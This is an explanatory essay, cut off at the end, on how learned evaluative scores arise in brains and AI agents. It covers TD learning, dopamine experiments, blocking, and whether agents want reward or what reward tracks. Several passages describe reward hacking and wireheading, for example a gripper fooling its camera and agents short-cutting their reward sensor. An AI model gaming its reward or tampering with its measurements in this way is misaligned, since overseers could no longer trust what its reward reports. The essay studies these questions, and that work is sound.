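# Learned evaluative scores in the brain and the things that values are about

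## What does it mean to use a score as a tool, or to value the score itself?

A learned evaluative score is a number, or something in a brain that behaves like one, that represents how good or bad a situation, plan or thought is, based on past experience. Many things that attract or repel an adult, such as a job offer, a friend's silence or the smell of a particular kitchen, had no such effect at birth. A common explanation in neuroscience and machine learning is that experience trains an evaluator in the brain, and the evaluator's output influences what the person does next. Engineers deliberately build similar evaluators into software. A person might want the things that score well or might want the high score itself, and it is hard to tell which.

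### Evaluators, rewards and the things they concern

A learned score is similar to the output of a simple classifier, a trained function that takes an input and returns a number. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns a number between 0 and 1. Programmers train the filter on examples instead of writing its rule by hand. They start with arbitrary parameters (internal numerical settings), give the function an email that people have already labelled, compare the output with the label, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough emails, the function returns high numbers for messages that resemble those labelled as spam, including new ones. A learned evaluator is the same kind of function, but its number represents how good something is. In a chess program, it takes a position and returns an estimate of the chance of winning.

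The score is a function f(x, w) that depends only on the input x and the parameters w learned in training. A player who wants the chess evaluator to return a higher number can therefore play better moves, feed it a position that is not on the board, or change w, but only the better moves win the game.

In principle, people have the same routes open to them. For example, a woman whose brother is seriously ill wants him to recover, and her learned score rises when she believes that he is recovering. The learned score is the number that the trained evaluator in her brain gives to a situation, plan or thought; depending on the author, the technical literature calls it a value function, a critic or valence. The reward signal trains this score. When something happens that the brain innately registers as good or bad, such as food or pain, the signal arrives and the brain shifts the score towards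 it, so that next time the score predicts the reward. Her score can therefore be high when no reward is arriving, as when she pictures the day he comes home. The object of her value is his recovery, which consists of events in his body, and his condition can change while everything in her head stays the same.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, illustrates how the reward signal relates to the learned score in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). He imagines an agent who starts with no desires and a little demon that can edit the desires in her head. The demon sees the reward signal and how far the agent thinks her desires are fulfilled. If a scenario carries 10 points of desire and the reward signal is −5, the demon lowers the desire. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting whatever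 the agent is thinking about. (Researchers call this step credit assignment.) The agent plans with her current desires. Reward has shaped them, but that alone doesn't make reward something she wants.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv dispute the assumption, common in neuroeconomics, that some neurons or brain regions have the specific purpose of encoding value. The activity of many neurons does vary with how much a subject values an option, but this can happen even if those neurons aren't there to encode value. If Hayden and Niv are right, a person's learned score is a summary of what many processes do jointly and has no single location in the brain. The score would still be distinct from its object, because whatever ranks a person's options is something other than the options. But it would be less clear what physical thing someone would be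 trying to change if she tried to raise the score directly.

### Means, ends and the sister's choice

Someone values a thing instrumentally when she wants it because it leads to something else she wants, and terminally when she wants it for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a person who wants chocolate. She therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, so she wants to get into the car, so she pockets the car keys. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and she no longer has a reason to drive or to take the keys. A terminal value can't lose its point in this way, because it doesn't depend on leading to something else.

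In everyday life the test is hard to run because means and ends tend to occur together. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, observes that people can then mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one, and that a thought experiment can separate them. His example is biodiversity, which may serve human interests, ecosystems and science. To find out whether somebody values it for itself, one can ask whether they would care about losing a rare rodent species if the loss affected nothing else.

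The sister's case needs the same approach, because her brother's recovery and her own high score nearly always occur together. Suppose she has three options. She can pay for his treatment, which raises her score only through his recovery and her learning of it. She can take a drug that keeps her score at its maximum whatever his condition. Or she can arrange to receive only good reports about him, which leaves her evaluator working normally but gives it false information.

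Suppose she pays for the treatment. On the guide reading of her motive, she wants him to get well, and the score is how her brain ranks the options. On the payoff reading, she wants a higher score and pays because treatment is a dependable way to raise it. His recovery is then only a means to the score, as the car keys were to the chocolate. The payment fits both readings equally well, but they differ on whether she should want the drug. If she wanted his recovery only for the sake of the score, the drug makes his recovery unnecessary, and she should prefer it as soon as it is cheaper than the treatment. If the score was only ever her guide, the drug gives her nothing she wanted and also makes the score useless as a guide. Similarly, on the payoff reading, the doctored reports are as good as a cure for as long as she believes them.

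Both readings are compatible with the sister always doing whatever scores highest. Byrnes treats it as close to a tautology that a brain picks the plan it finds more desirable, all things considered. When the sister imagines taking the drug, her current evaluator scores a future in which she feels fine and her brother goes without treatment. That score can be low, even though her score within the imagined future would be at its maximum. Ranking plans by the score they get now therefore differs from ranking them by the score they would produce later, and the payoff reading requires the later score to be what counts.

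The payoff reading can also be applied to machines. In *The Stamp Collector*, Soares (2015) describes a robot that collects stamps, and a critic who objects that the robot is really maximising an internal stamp counter. Soares answers that if it is puzzling how a robot could select futures by the stamps in them, it is just as puzzling how it could select them by the reading on a counter, so the objection explains neither. In his account, the robot uses its sensor data to build a model of how things are and what would follow from each action, then takes the action that leads to the most stamps according to that model. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the guide reading is incoherent. It tells us less about the sister, because we can't stipulate how she works as Soares does for his robot.

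Reference works can switch between the two readings within a single definition. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, an entry on a site for AI safety research, begins by defining a terminal value as an end in itself. It then gives maximising the function as the terminal value of an artificial general intelligence with a utility or reward function. But an agent can have its brother's health as its end, and use a function that returns high numbers for healthy brothers to find futures in which he is healthy. Making the function return a high number is a different end, which the drug would achieve. The entry does add that nobody knows how far the concept applies to living things.

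The sister's motives can also be mixed. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, in which reward is all the agent cares about. He thinks nearly everyone has something like the weak drive and almost no one has the strong one. But he warns that the relationship between felt pleasure and the reward signal is complicated, so wanting to feel good is not quite the same as wanting the signal. The sister could want her brother to be well and also want, a little, to stop feeling wretched. If she paid for his treatment and then took something to get through the night, that would be poor evidence that she had cared only about her score.

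### Wireheading, and two questions that people run together

Taking the drug is a case of wireheading, which means driving or altering the reward signal or the learned score directly, without bringing about what it exists to track. The term goes back to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. Writers on AI have since defined it in slightly different ways. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a wireheading agent as one that short-cuts its reward sensor. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward. It treats this as a special case of earning a high score by an unintended solution, which the paper calls reward hacking and others call specification gaming. Its example of this wider category is a robotic gripper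 that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

That gripper is much like the sister who arranges for good news. In both cases the evaluator works as it should, but its input is faulty. One could say that both have tampered with an observation channel, which would make them wireheaders by the paper's definition, or that both have found an unintended way to satisfy an intact evaluator, which would be specification gaming. The border is blurry here, and it matters little which side the doctored reports fall on. According to the paper, the distinction is useful in practice because a better specification of the reward can cure specification gaming, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal.

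A more important distinction is between two targets that an agent might have inside itself. In reward optimisation, the agent aims at its reward signal, even if the task goes undone. In a form of grader optimisation, it aims at a high output from its own evaluator, which is the learned score. People understandably confuse the two. The score is a prediction of the reward, so after good training, options that rank high on one tend to rank high on the other. Everyday English also uses "reward" for the signal, the feeling and the pay cheque.

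Two imaginary pills show the difference between aiming at the reward signal and aiming at the learned score. The first sets off the sister's reward signal each time she swallows it and has no other immediate effect. The second holds her learned score at its maximum and leaves the reward signal at its usual level. If she aims at the reward signal, she wants the first pill but not the second, which would only make her worse at predicting when reward is coming. If she aims at the learned score, the second pill is all she needs. If she aims at her brother's recovery, neither pill helps. So even a sound argument that agents do not generally pursue their reward signal leaves open whether they pursue their learned score, and vice versa.

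The first of these targets is in dispute. Everitt and Hutter hold that reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by reward, fails for generally intelligent agents because it gives them an incentive to short-cut the sensor. Byrnes holds that an agent that plans ahead with a learned world-model is generally not trying to maximise the reward signal. They disagree partly because they describe different agents. Everitt and Hutter's agent has more reward as its goal, while the desires of Byrnes's agent result from the demon's crude edits. Everitt and Hutter's proposed repair applies the guide reading to the reward signal. Their agent uses the signal to learn a utility function, a ranking of outcomes by how good they are. A constraint on its actions, stated in terms of its own beliefs, then removes the incentive to wirehead without the designers having to list which actions would count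 as wireheading.

### What a mechanism was for

The sister has a learned score because such scores brought her reward, but that history doesn't show that she is ultimately after reward, as the payoff reading claims. Evolution gave animals reward signals because those signals helped them to reproduce, so the same reasoning would imply that people are ultimately after reproduction, yet people use contraception.

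Yudkowsky uses food as an example in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds directed people to sugar and fat, which were scarce. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry that makes people want more food like the food they just ate. Taste buds have stayed the same while the food supply has changed, and ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than any of the foods that shaped their evolution. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone who deliberately set out to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds worked to maximize fitness,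 people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

In the longer passage that the wiki reproduces, Tooby and Cosmides explain that this is because natural selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to a particular situation. It can only leave behind mechanisms that worked on average in the past. Yudkowsky compares these mechanisms to a screwdriver. Its designer meant it for screws, but a murderer can buy it as a weapon and drop it, and a child can pick it up and use it as a chisel. The designer's purpose explains why the screwdriver exists but is not present in it.

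So even though the sister's score came about through reward, it doesn't follow that she wants reward, just as it doesn't follow that she wants descendants because her reward system came about through reproduction. But the argument does not particularly support the guide reading either. Even if the score evolved because it kept people attentive to the real condition of their relatives, that would only explain what the mechanism was for, and its owner might still care only about how she feels. Yudkowsky, for example, likes the taste of chocolate and wishes it did less harm, and he would accept a redesign of the chocolate or of his own biochemistry.

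## How does a brain learn to score things, and how does the score steer behaviour?

Byrnes's demon edits desires by crude rules of thumb. Machine learning has an exact rule for much the same job, called temporal-difference learning, and many neuroscientists think the brain uses something close to it. The rule trains an evaluator to predict how much reward is still to come. It compares each prediction with the one made a moment later and corrects the earlier one, so the evaluator can learn before the reward arrives.

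### A tone, a pause and some juice

Let V(s) stand for the learned score of a situation s. When an animal passes from s to the next situation, s′, and collects a reward r on the way, the prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the longer the animal has to wait for it. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, which uses this equation to model dopamine, notes that δ stays at zero if the evaluator predicts perfectly. Otherwise the rule moves the old score part of the way towards the newer estimate:

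new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

α is the learning rate. V(s) is a guess made before the step, and r + γV(s′) is a guess made after it, when part of the outcome is known. If the later guess is higher, the earlier one was probably too low.

Suppose a thirsty monkey hears a tone and, after a short pause, gets a squirt of juice worth 8 points of reward. In this example, γ is 1, α is 0.5, and every score starts at 0. The tone comes rarely and without warning, so we assume that the wait before the tone keeps a score of 0.

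On the first trial, nothing changes until the juice arrives. Then δ = 8 + 0 − 0 = 8, and the pause's score rises to 4. On the second trial, the monkey moves from a tone worth 0 into a pause worth 4. It has had no juice yet, but δ = 0 + 4 − 0 = 4, and the tone's score rises to 2. The juice then produces an error of only 8 − 4 = 4, because the pause's score already predicted half of it.

| Trial | δ when the tone starts | δ when the pause starts | δ when the juice arrives | Tone's score afterwards | Pause's score afterwards |
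|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| After many | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

During learning, the error moves from the juice to the tone. If γ were 0.9, the score of the pause would still settle at 8, but the score of the tone would settle at 7.2 because the tone is one step further from the juice. If the juice then didn't come, δ would be 0 + 0 − 8 = −8, and the score of the pause would drop to 4.

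The tone gets its score from the score of the pause, never directly from juice. This lets the method connect events far apart in time, but a wrong score can also train other wrong scores. The prediction error differs from both the reward signal and the learned score. When the fully trained monkey gets its juice, the reward signal and the score of the pause are both 8, but the prediction error is 0.

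### Dopamine and the prediction error

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in brief bursts, and the bursts look a lot like δ. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, combined the recordings with the theory and argued that these neurons in primates apparently signal errors in predicting rewarding events. According to *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, the neurons burst when an animal gets a reward it could not predict. They don't burst for the same reward once a stimulus reliably signals it, and if an expected reward doesn't come, their firing drops below its usual level. These responses correspond to the monkey's 8, 0 and −8.

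The burst also moves from the reward to the cue during training. Earlier studies reviewed in *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* found this shift in dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that receives dopamine from the midbrain. Schultz (2012), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, describes monkeys working through a task with several steps, where the response at each step matched the difference between the total of future rewards and the monkey's prediction of it. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists about two dozen monkey studies in support of the prediction-error account. It also stresses that a cue and a reward occurring close together isn't enough for learning, because the reward has to be unexpected. This explains "blocking", in which a cue that adds no information gains no score.

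The match isn't perfect. Some experiments found dopamine release at both the cue and the reward even in well-trained animals. *Model-based predictions for dopamine*, by Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues, reviews findings that the errors reflect other features of an expected outcome as well as how good it is. The size of the response also depends on recent history. According to *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a forum post by a researcher who builds models of these circuits, four food pellets cause a large response in an animal that has never had more than four in the experiment. If it has recently had ten, the response is about four tenths as large. The researcher infers that people aren't maximising any single quantity, which would make it harder to say what someone who "maximises her score" is maximising.

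### Does the brain learn forwards or backwards?

Recordings can show that dopamine accompanies surprise, but not that it causes learning. To test whether it does, experimenters use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. One informative test comes from the main dispute over the prediction-error account.

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and others proposed that the brain mainly learns backwards, by checking what came before each reward. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 squirts of juice, each of them after a tone. Looking forwards, a tone leads to juice 10% of the time. Looking backwards, a tone preceded the juice 100% of the time. In their model, ANCCR, the brain stores the backward figure and works out the forward one when it needs it, using Bayes' rule:

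P(juice after tone) = P(tone before juice) × P(juice) / P(tone) = 1 × 10/100 = 10%

The difference matters for extinction, in which a cue keeps coming without its reward until the animal stops responding. If the reward returns, animals usually start responding again much faster than they first learned to. Simple temporal-difference learning has trouble explaining this, because the missing rewards drive the tone's score back to zero and erase what the animal learned. Its defenders therefore add hidden contexts to the model, so that the animal can learn that the tone means juice in one context and nothing in another, and switch back quickly. On the backward account, the animal learns by looking back from rewards, so its memory that tones come before juice survives when the rewards stop. Only its estimate of how often juice comes falls to zero.

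This implies, oddly, that rewards that arrive without the cue should erase the memory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice. Two tones, A and B, each brought sucrose half the time. One group then heard only A, without sucrose, until the mice stopped licking in anticipation. A second group also heard A without sucrose, but mixed with B trials that still brought sucrose. Both groups then went through ordinary extinction of B. When both tones brought sucrose again, the first group started licking to A within a few trials. The second group relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never did.

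The optogenetic version repeated the second group's training, except that a laser silenced midbrain dopamine neurons for five seconds after each sucrose delivery on B trials. These mice drank normally and later relearned A quickly. Control mice, which got the laser but lacked the light-sensitive protein, relearned it slowly. So the erasure depended on dopamine at the moment of reward, even though tone A had not sounded on those trials.

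One of the hidden-context models reproduced the difference between the first two groups but not the laser result, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation could be the reason. So they ran a stricter test, in which mice had five daily sessions of A without sucrose, followed by sessions of rewarded B trials. If hidden contexts protect the memory, the first sessions should have kept it safe from the later rewards. The mice still relearned A slowly, even though the rewards came more than two days after they had stopped responding to it.

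This is good evidence against one family of explanations, but it comes from a preprint by the group that proposed the rival theory, and the same group ran the simulations of its opponents' models. Other researchers still build on the older account. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, for instance, treats the link between dopamine bursts and δ as canonical and examines how a circuit could compute δ. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) extend the challengers' case to the slow rises in dopamine that can occur as an animal gets closer to a reward.

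The dispute is therefore open but narrow. On both accounts, the animal acts on a prediction of reward, and dopamine affects what the animal learns. The accounts differ on whether the brain stores that prediction or computes it from a memory of which events came before which.

### Actors, critics and thought assessors

In the actor-critic design, which is common in machine learning, an actor selects actions and a critic supplies the learned score, a prediction of reward. The same δ trains both. If an action leads to a better outcome than the critic predicted, the critic raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. With enough practice, the actor can perform a habitual action without involving the critic until the action is over.

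*Human preferences as RL critic values* claims that extensive experiments have established a similar division in the brain, with the basal ganglia as the actor and the dopamine system as the critic. But sources place the critic in different areas. The post favours the amygdala and related areas, *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* suggests the orbitofrontal cortex, and Byrnes chooses part of the striatum, which belongs to the basal ganglia. The post describes its difference from Byrnes as purely terminological. Still, the division itself seems better supported than any particular account of where the actor and critic are located, which fits Hayden and Niv's doubts about dedicated value regions.

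Extending these findings from animals to people is also a big step. Most of the good evidence involves short and easy predictions, such as a light that comes on exactly three seconds before food. The post extends the critic to abstract preferences, such as valuing freedom, but admits that nobody has direct data on these. A commenter objects that heroin would excite his reward system, yet he doesn't prefer heroin. The post's author replies that when someone thinks about life as an addict, the critic gives that thought a very low score too. But if the consequences don't occur to the person, the decision rests on the critic's prediction that the heroin will be wonderful. The reply seems right for people who plan methodically but less reassuring for everyone else, since it makes the score depend on which thought is in mind.

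Byrnes builds his account around the scoring of thoughts. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and learns from scratch during life. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI, he puts it at over 90% of the brain. The Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits.

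*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, by Byrnes, describes what happens when a thought such as "I'm going to open the window" comes up in the cortex. Learned functions that he calls thought assessors each turn the thought into a single number. The biggest, his version of the critic, predicts valence, which is the innate Steering Subsystem's overall score for or against the thought. Hundreds of smaller ones predict bodily reactions such as salivation, goosebumps or a racing heart. The Steering Subsystem combines these numbers with information about the state of the body and sets the actual valence. Sometimes it passes on the critic's prediction. At other times it applies an innate rule instead, such as making the valence positive when the body is short of salt and a salty taste is coming. If the valence is positive, the person acts on the thought. Signals from the Steering Subsystem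 then train the assessors to predict better.

It is well established that animals learn from surprising rewards, that dopamine is involved, and that bodily need changes what animals will work for. The hundreds of separate assessors, their locations and the exact division of labour are Byrnes's hypothesis. He presents it as his own framework and does not particularly try to show that it is better than the alternatives. An essay in Asterisk, *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, calls it a remarkable synthesis, although its author had himself proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals.

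### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A stored score can only reflect what has already happened to an animal. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) created a situation in which all of a rat's experience was misleading.

The experiment used twelve rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Touching the levers didn't change what the rats got. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall, and to approach and nibble the sugar lever.

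The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever stayed the same, and they went on ignoring the third lever. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and most of their reactions were now the tongue movements that rats make to tastes they like. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever repelled them again, though less than before.

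Temporal-difference learning with a stored score predicts the wrong behaviour here. Training had given the salt lever a negative score, and the rats tasted no salt between the injection and the test, so no prediction error could have corrected it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that ordinary planning fails too. A rat that used its world-model to look up what the lever led to, and then recalled how good that had been, would find only memories of disgust. They conclude that the lever brought the coming saltiness to mind, and that the rat's brain valued saltiness afresh based on the body's current state.

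Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Incentive salience is the pull of a cue, or "wanting", as distinct from "liking" what it leads to. The equation adds log κ to the remembered value, where κ represents the current state of the brain. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the value doesn't change. If the salt lever's remembered value is −4 and salt shortage raises log κ to 6, its new value is +2. The equation alone doesn't explain why the sugar lever's value stayed the same. For that, the rat also needs to know which lever goes with salt.

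Byrnes believes the thought assessors gave roughly the same output, a prediction of salt, before and after the injection, but the Steering Subsystem responded to it differently. He isn't certain, because the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed. If so, their critic could have learned from ordinary meals that salt is good when the body lacks it, and a stored score would explain the result. Byrnes thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

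Dopamine's role is uncertain too. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and salt shortage together raised a marker of neural activity in several dopamine-related areas. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't change salt appetite. The salt lever's new appeal may therefore not depend on dopamine there, although that study tested salt appetite and not the response to a learned cue.

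### When the outcome loses its value

In outcome-devaluation studies, experimenters teach an animal to work for a food and then make the food worthless to it, for instance by pairing it with illness. They then test whether the animal keeps working when no food arrives. It should stop if it considers what the food is now worth, and carry on if it follows a stored score.

Animals show both goal-directed and habitual behaviour, and *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, reviews evidence that the two depend on partly distinct systems in the brain. Practice matters a great deal. Byrnes cites a 1982 experiment by Adams in which heavily trained animals kept responding after the food was devalued. The natural explanation is that the action had acquired a score, so the animal no longer needed to think about the food. Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility,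 that long training makes the animal's expectation of the outcome less specific. An animal that expects "something tasty" may not connect it with the food that made it ill. So persistence alone doesn't prove that a stored score controls the behaviour.

Bodily need also doesn't always change behaviour. Byrnes describes a study by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead, they favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Otherwise, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Unlike the rats in the salt experiment, these rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water was especially good when they were thirsty.

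Byrnes thinks the delay explains much of the difference. The salt lever came immediately before the salt, whereas the thirsty rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. On his account, predictions of bodily reactions extend only a few steps or seconds ahead, while predictions of valence extend much further. Balleine's early work gives this some support. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but rarely opened the flap, so pressing still followed the old score while opening the flap reflected their present lack of hunger. Differences between salt and sugar water could also matter, and Byrnes warns that such experiments are hard to interpret even for someone who accepts his framework.

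Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

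## Why would learning attach value to things in the world and not to the score?

Dickinson drank too much wine in Sicily, but watermelon made him gag the next morning. Credit assignment, the job of Byrnes's demon, forms such links. Byrnes thinks the crudeness of this process explains a lot about what people want. If he is right, people come to value food, friends and healthy brothers because they were thinking about those things, and usually not about the reward signal itself, when reward arrived.

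### What gets the credit

Byrnes thinks that, as a first approximation, the brain follows the demon's simple rule and credits whatever thought is active when the surprise arrives. This leads to mistakes. He retells a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found love, but discovered later that evening that she was coming down with flu. Similarly, someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may become fonder of hard work, or of the underwear they were wearing.

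Timing also affects what gets the credit. Suppose a man is walking and thinking about last night's television when somebody punches him in the back. If the update were instantaneous, he would wince at the thought of the programme from then on. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this because the update comes a moment later, after attention has turned to the pain. With nausea, the gap is much longer. Neurons that represent tastes stay in a flagged state for several hours after they fire, and nausea lowers the score of whatever is still flagged. This makes sense because poisons often take that long to work. The wine and the watermelon would both have been flagged that evening. Perhaps the watermelon got the blame because Dickinson had drunk wine many times before without being ill.

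Some links also form more easily than others. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before illness, but they don't easily learn to link a sound with illness or a taste with a shock.

A score can only attach to a concept the person already has. Someone can like football because her world-model contains a concept of football, but she can't like, or plan to bring about, a pattern she has never conceived of. So before she can want the reward signal itself, she needs a concept of it, and that concept has to be in her mind at the right moment. A toddler eating candy has a concept of candy but not of a reward signal.

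A concept can keep its score without any record of why it gained it. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket only because he wanted to check Twitter. After a while he was taking it out with no idea why, because reaching for it had gained a score of its own. He suspects that the brain's algorithms don't distinguish between instrumental and terminal values, which might be why people find it hard to say which of their own values are which. The payoff reading requires that the brother's recovery be wanted as a step towards reward, but the learning rule only raises the score attached to his recovery and stores nothing about what the score is for.

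### Why the first good predictor keeps the credit

People can learn about the reward signal later, for instance in a neuroscience lecture, but they don't then start to crave it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes explains this by saying that credit assignment works by "finders keepers". The first concept that predicts a reward well removes the prediction error, and without an error, concepts learned later get no credit.

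He connects this to blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in the late 1960s. In a typical version, one group of rats first learns that a noise comes before a shock. Then the noise and a light come on together before the shock. A second group gets only this second stage. When the experimenter later turns on the light alone, the second group fears it much more than the first does. Both groups had the light paired with the shock equally often, but during those pairings the shock surprised only the second group.

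A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 captures this:

ΔV = α(r − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in one cue's score, and ΣV is the sum of the scores of all the cues present. As before, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is a prediction error, as in temporal-difference learning, except that the rule has no time steps and all the cues present share one error.

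Let α be 0.5 and r be 1. The first time a child eats candy, the error is 1 and candy's score rises to 0.5. The second time, the error is 0.5 and the score rises to 0.75. After ten trials, the score is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999. The child then learns that candy sets off a reward signal in her brain, and the next time she eats some she has both concepts in mind. The error is about 0.001, so each concept's score gains about 0.0005. The two scores then add to exactly 1, the error is zero, and the scores stop changing.

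If both concepts had been in her mind from the first piece, the error would have been 1 and each concept would have gained 0.5. The sum would again have been 1, and learning would have stopped.

| What was in mind | Final score of candy | Final score of "the reward signal in my brain" |
|---|---|---|
| Candy alone for ten trials, then both | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| Both from the first trial | 0.5 | 0.5 |

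The two rows differ only in the order in which the child acquires the two concepts. The reward is the same in both.

The evidence for blocking comes largely from animals learning about lights and noises, and the extension to abstract concepts is Byrnes's own. Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two families of theories. In one, which includes Kamin's and the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an animal learns nothing from a shock or reward it already expects. In the other, the cue loses its effectiveness, for example because the animal has stopped attending to it. Both imply that a cue gets little credit if it is added after another cue already predicts the outcome. But under the second, if the reward changed later, an animal that had learned to ignore the added cue might still be slow to credit it.

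Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a bigger reward ends the protection immediately. If the candy now brings a reward of 2, the error is 1 and both concepts gain 0.5, including the blocked one. Experiments by Kamin and others support this: a stronger shock in the second stage weakens blocking. So blocking protects a person from wanting the signal only while her rewards are roughly what she expects. A drug that brings far more reward than anything before it creates a large error, and whatever she is thinking about when it takes effect can gain a lot of score.

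Byrnes's own attitude to cocaine fits this. He has never taken it, and although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, imagining it leaves him mostly neutral. Reading about how cocaine acts on the brain has changed his world-model but barely changed his learned score, because credit assignment responds strongly to experience and weakly to hearsay. For the same reason, people get addicted to cocaine after using it and not after reading about it.

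### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Credit assignment also explains why Byrnes expects nearly everyone to have a weak wireheading drive (wanting more reward, other things equal) and almost nobody to have a strong one (caring about nothing else). Reward, or the feeling that goes with it, will sometimes be on a person's mind when something turns out better than expected, and will then get some of the credit. Its share should be small because credit favours whatever comes slightly before the prediction error, and the feeling arrives with the error or after it. A strong drive would require that nothing else had ever gained credit, but food, friendship and many other things have.

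This argument depends on what "strong" means. Byrnes has also described the strong drive as a willingness to do anything for a higher reward signal, and an agent could fit that description while valuing other things. If a walk with a friend scores 1 and the drug scores 1,000, the agent will almost always choose the drug, even though friendship has gained credit too. Byrnes's argument shows that reward is unlikely to be anyone's only value, but it leaves open the possibility that reward could overwhelm the others, as it may in severe addiction.

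Byrnes counts "feeling good" as a reward concept in a broad sense, but blocking may apply to it less than to the technical concept of a reward signal. Children eat candy for years before they hear of reward signals, so the technical concept fits the first row of the table well. But a child may already have some idea of what feeling good is like when she first eats candy, which would put that concept in the second row.

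The feeling might still gain less value than candy because of its timing. Suppose its learning rate is 0.1 because it comes slightly too late, while candy's is 0.5. If both are present from the start, candy ends up with about 0.83 of the value and the feeling with about 0.17, which reasonably describes a weak drive. Blocking therefore explains quite well why people don't crave activity in their midbrains, but it explains less well why they want things other than feeling good. The sister cared about her brother long before she had heard of dopamine, but probably not before she knew how nice it felt to have him around.

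### Turner's argument about machines

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that what an agent ends up wanting depends on which computations those were. A well-trained agent will therefore not necessarily want reward. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal, and Turner says that even after a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, he believed such an agent would want reward.

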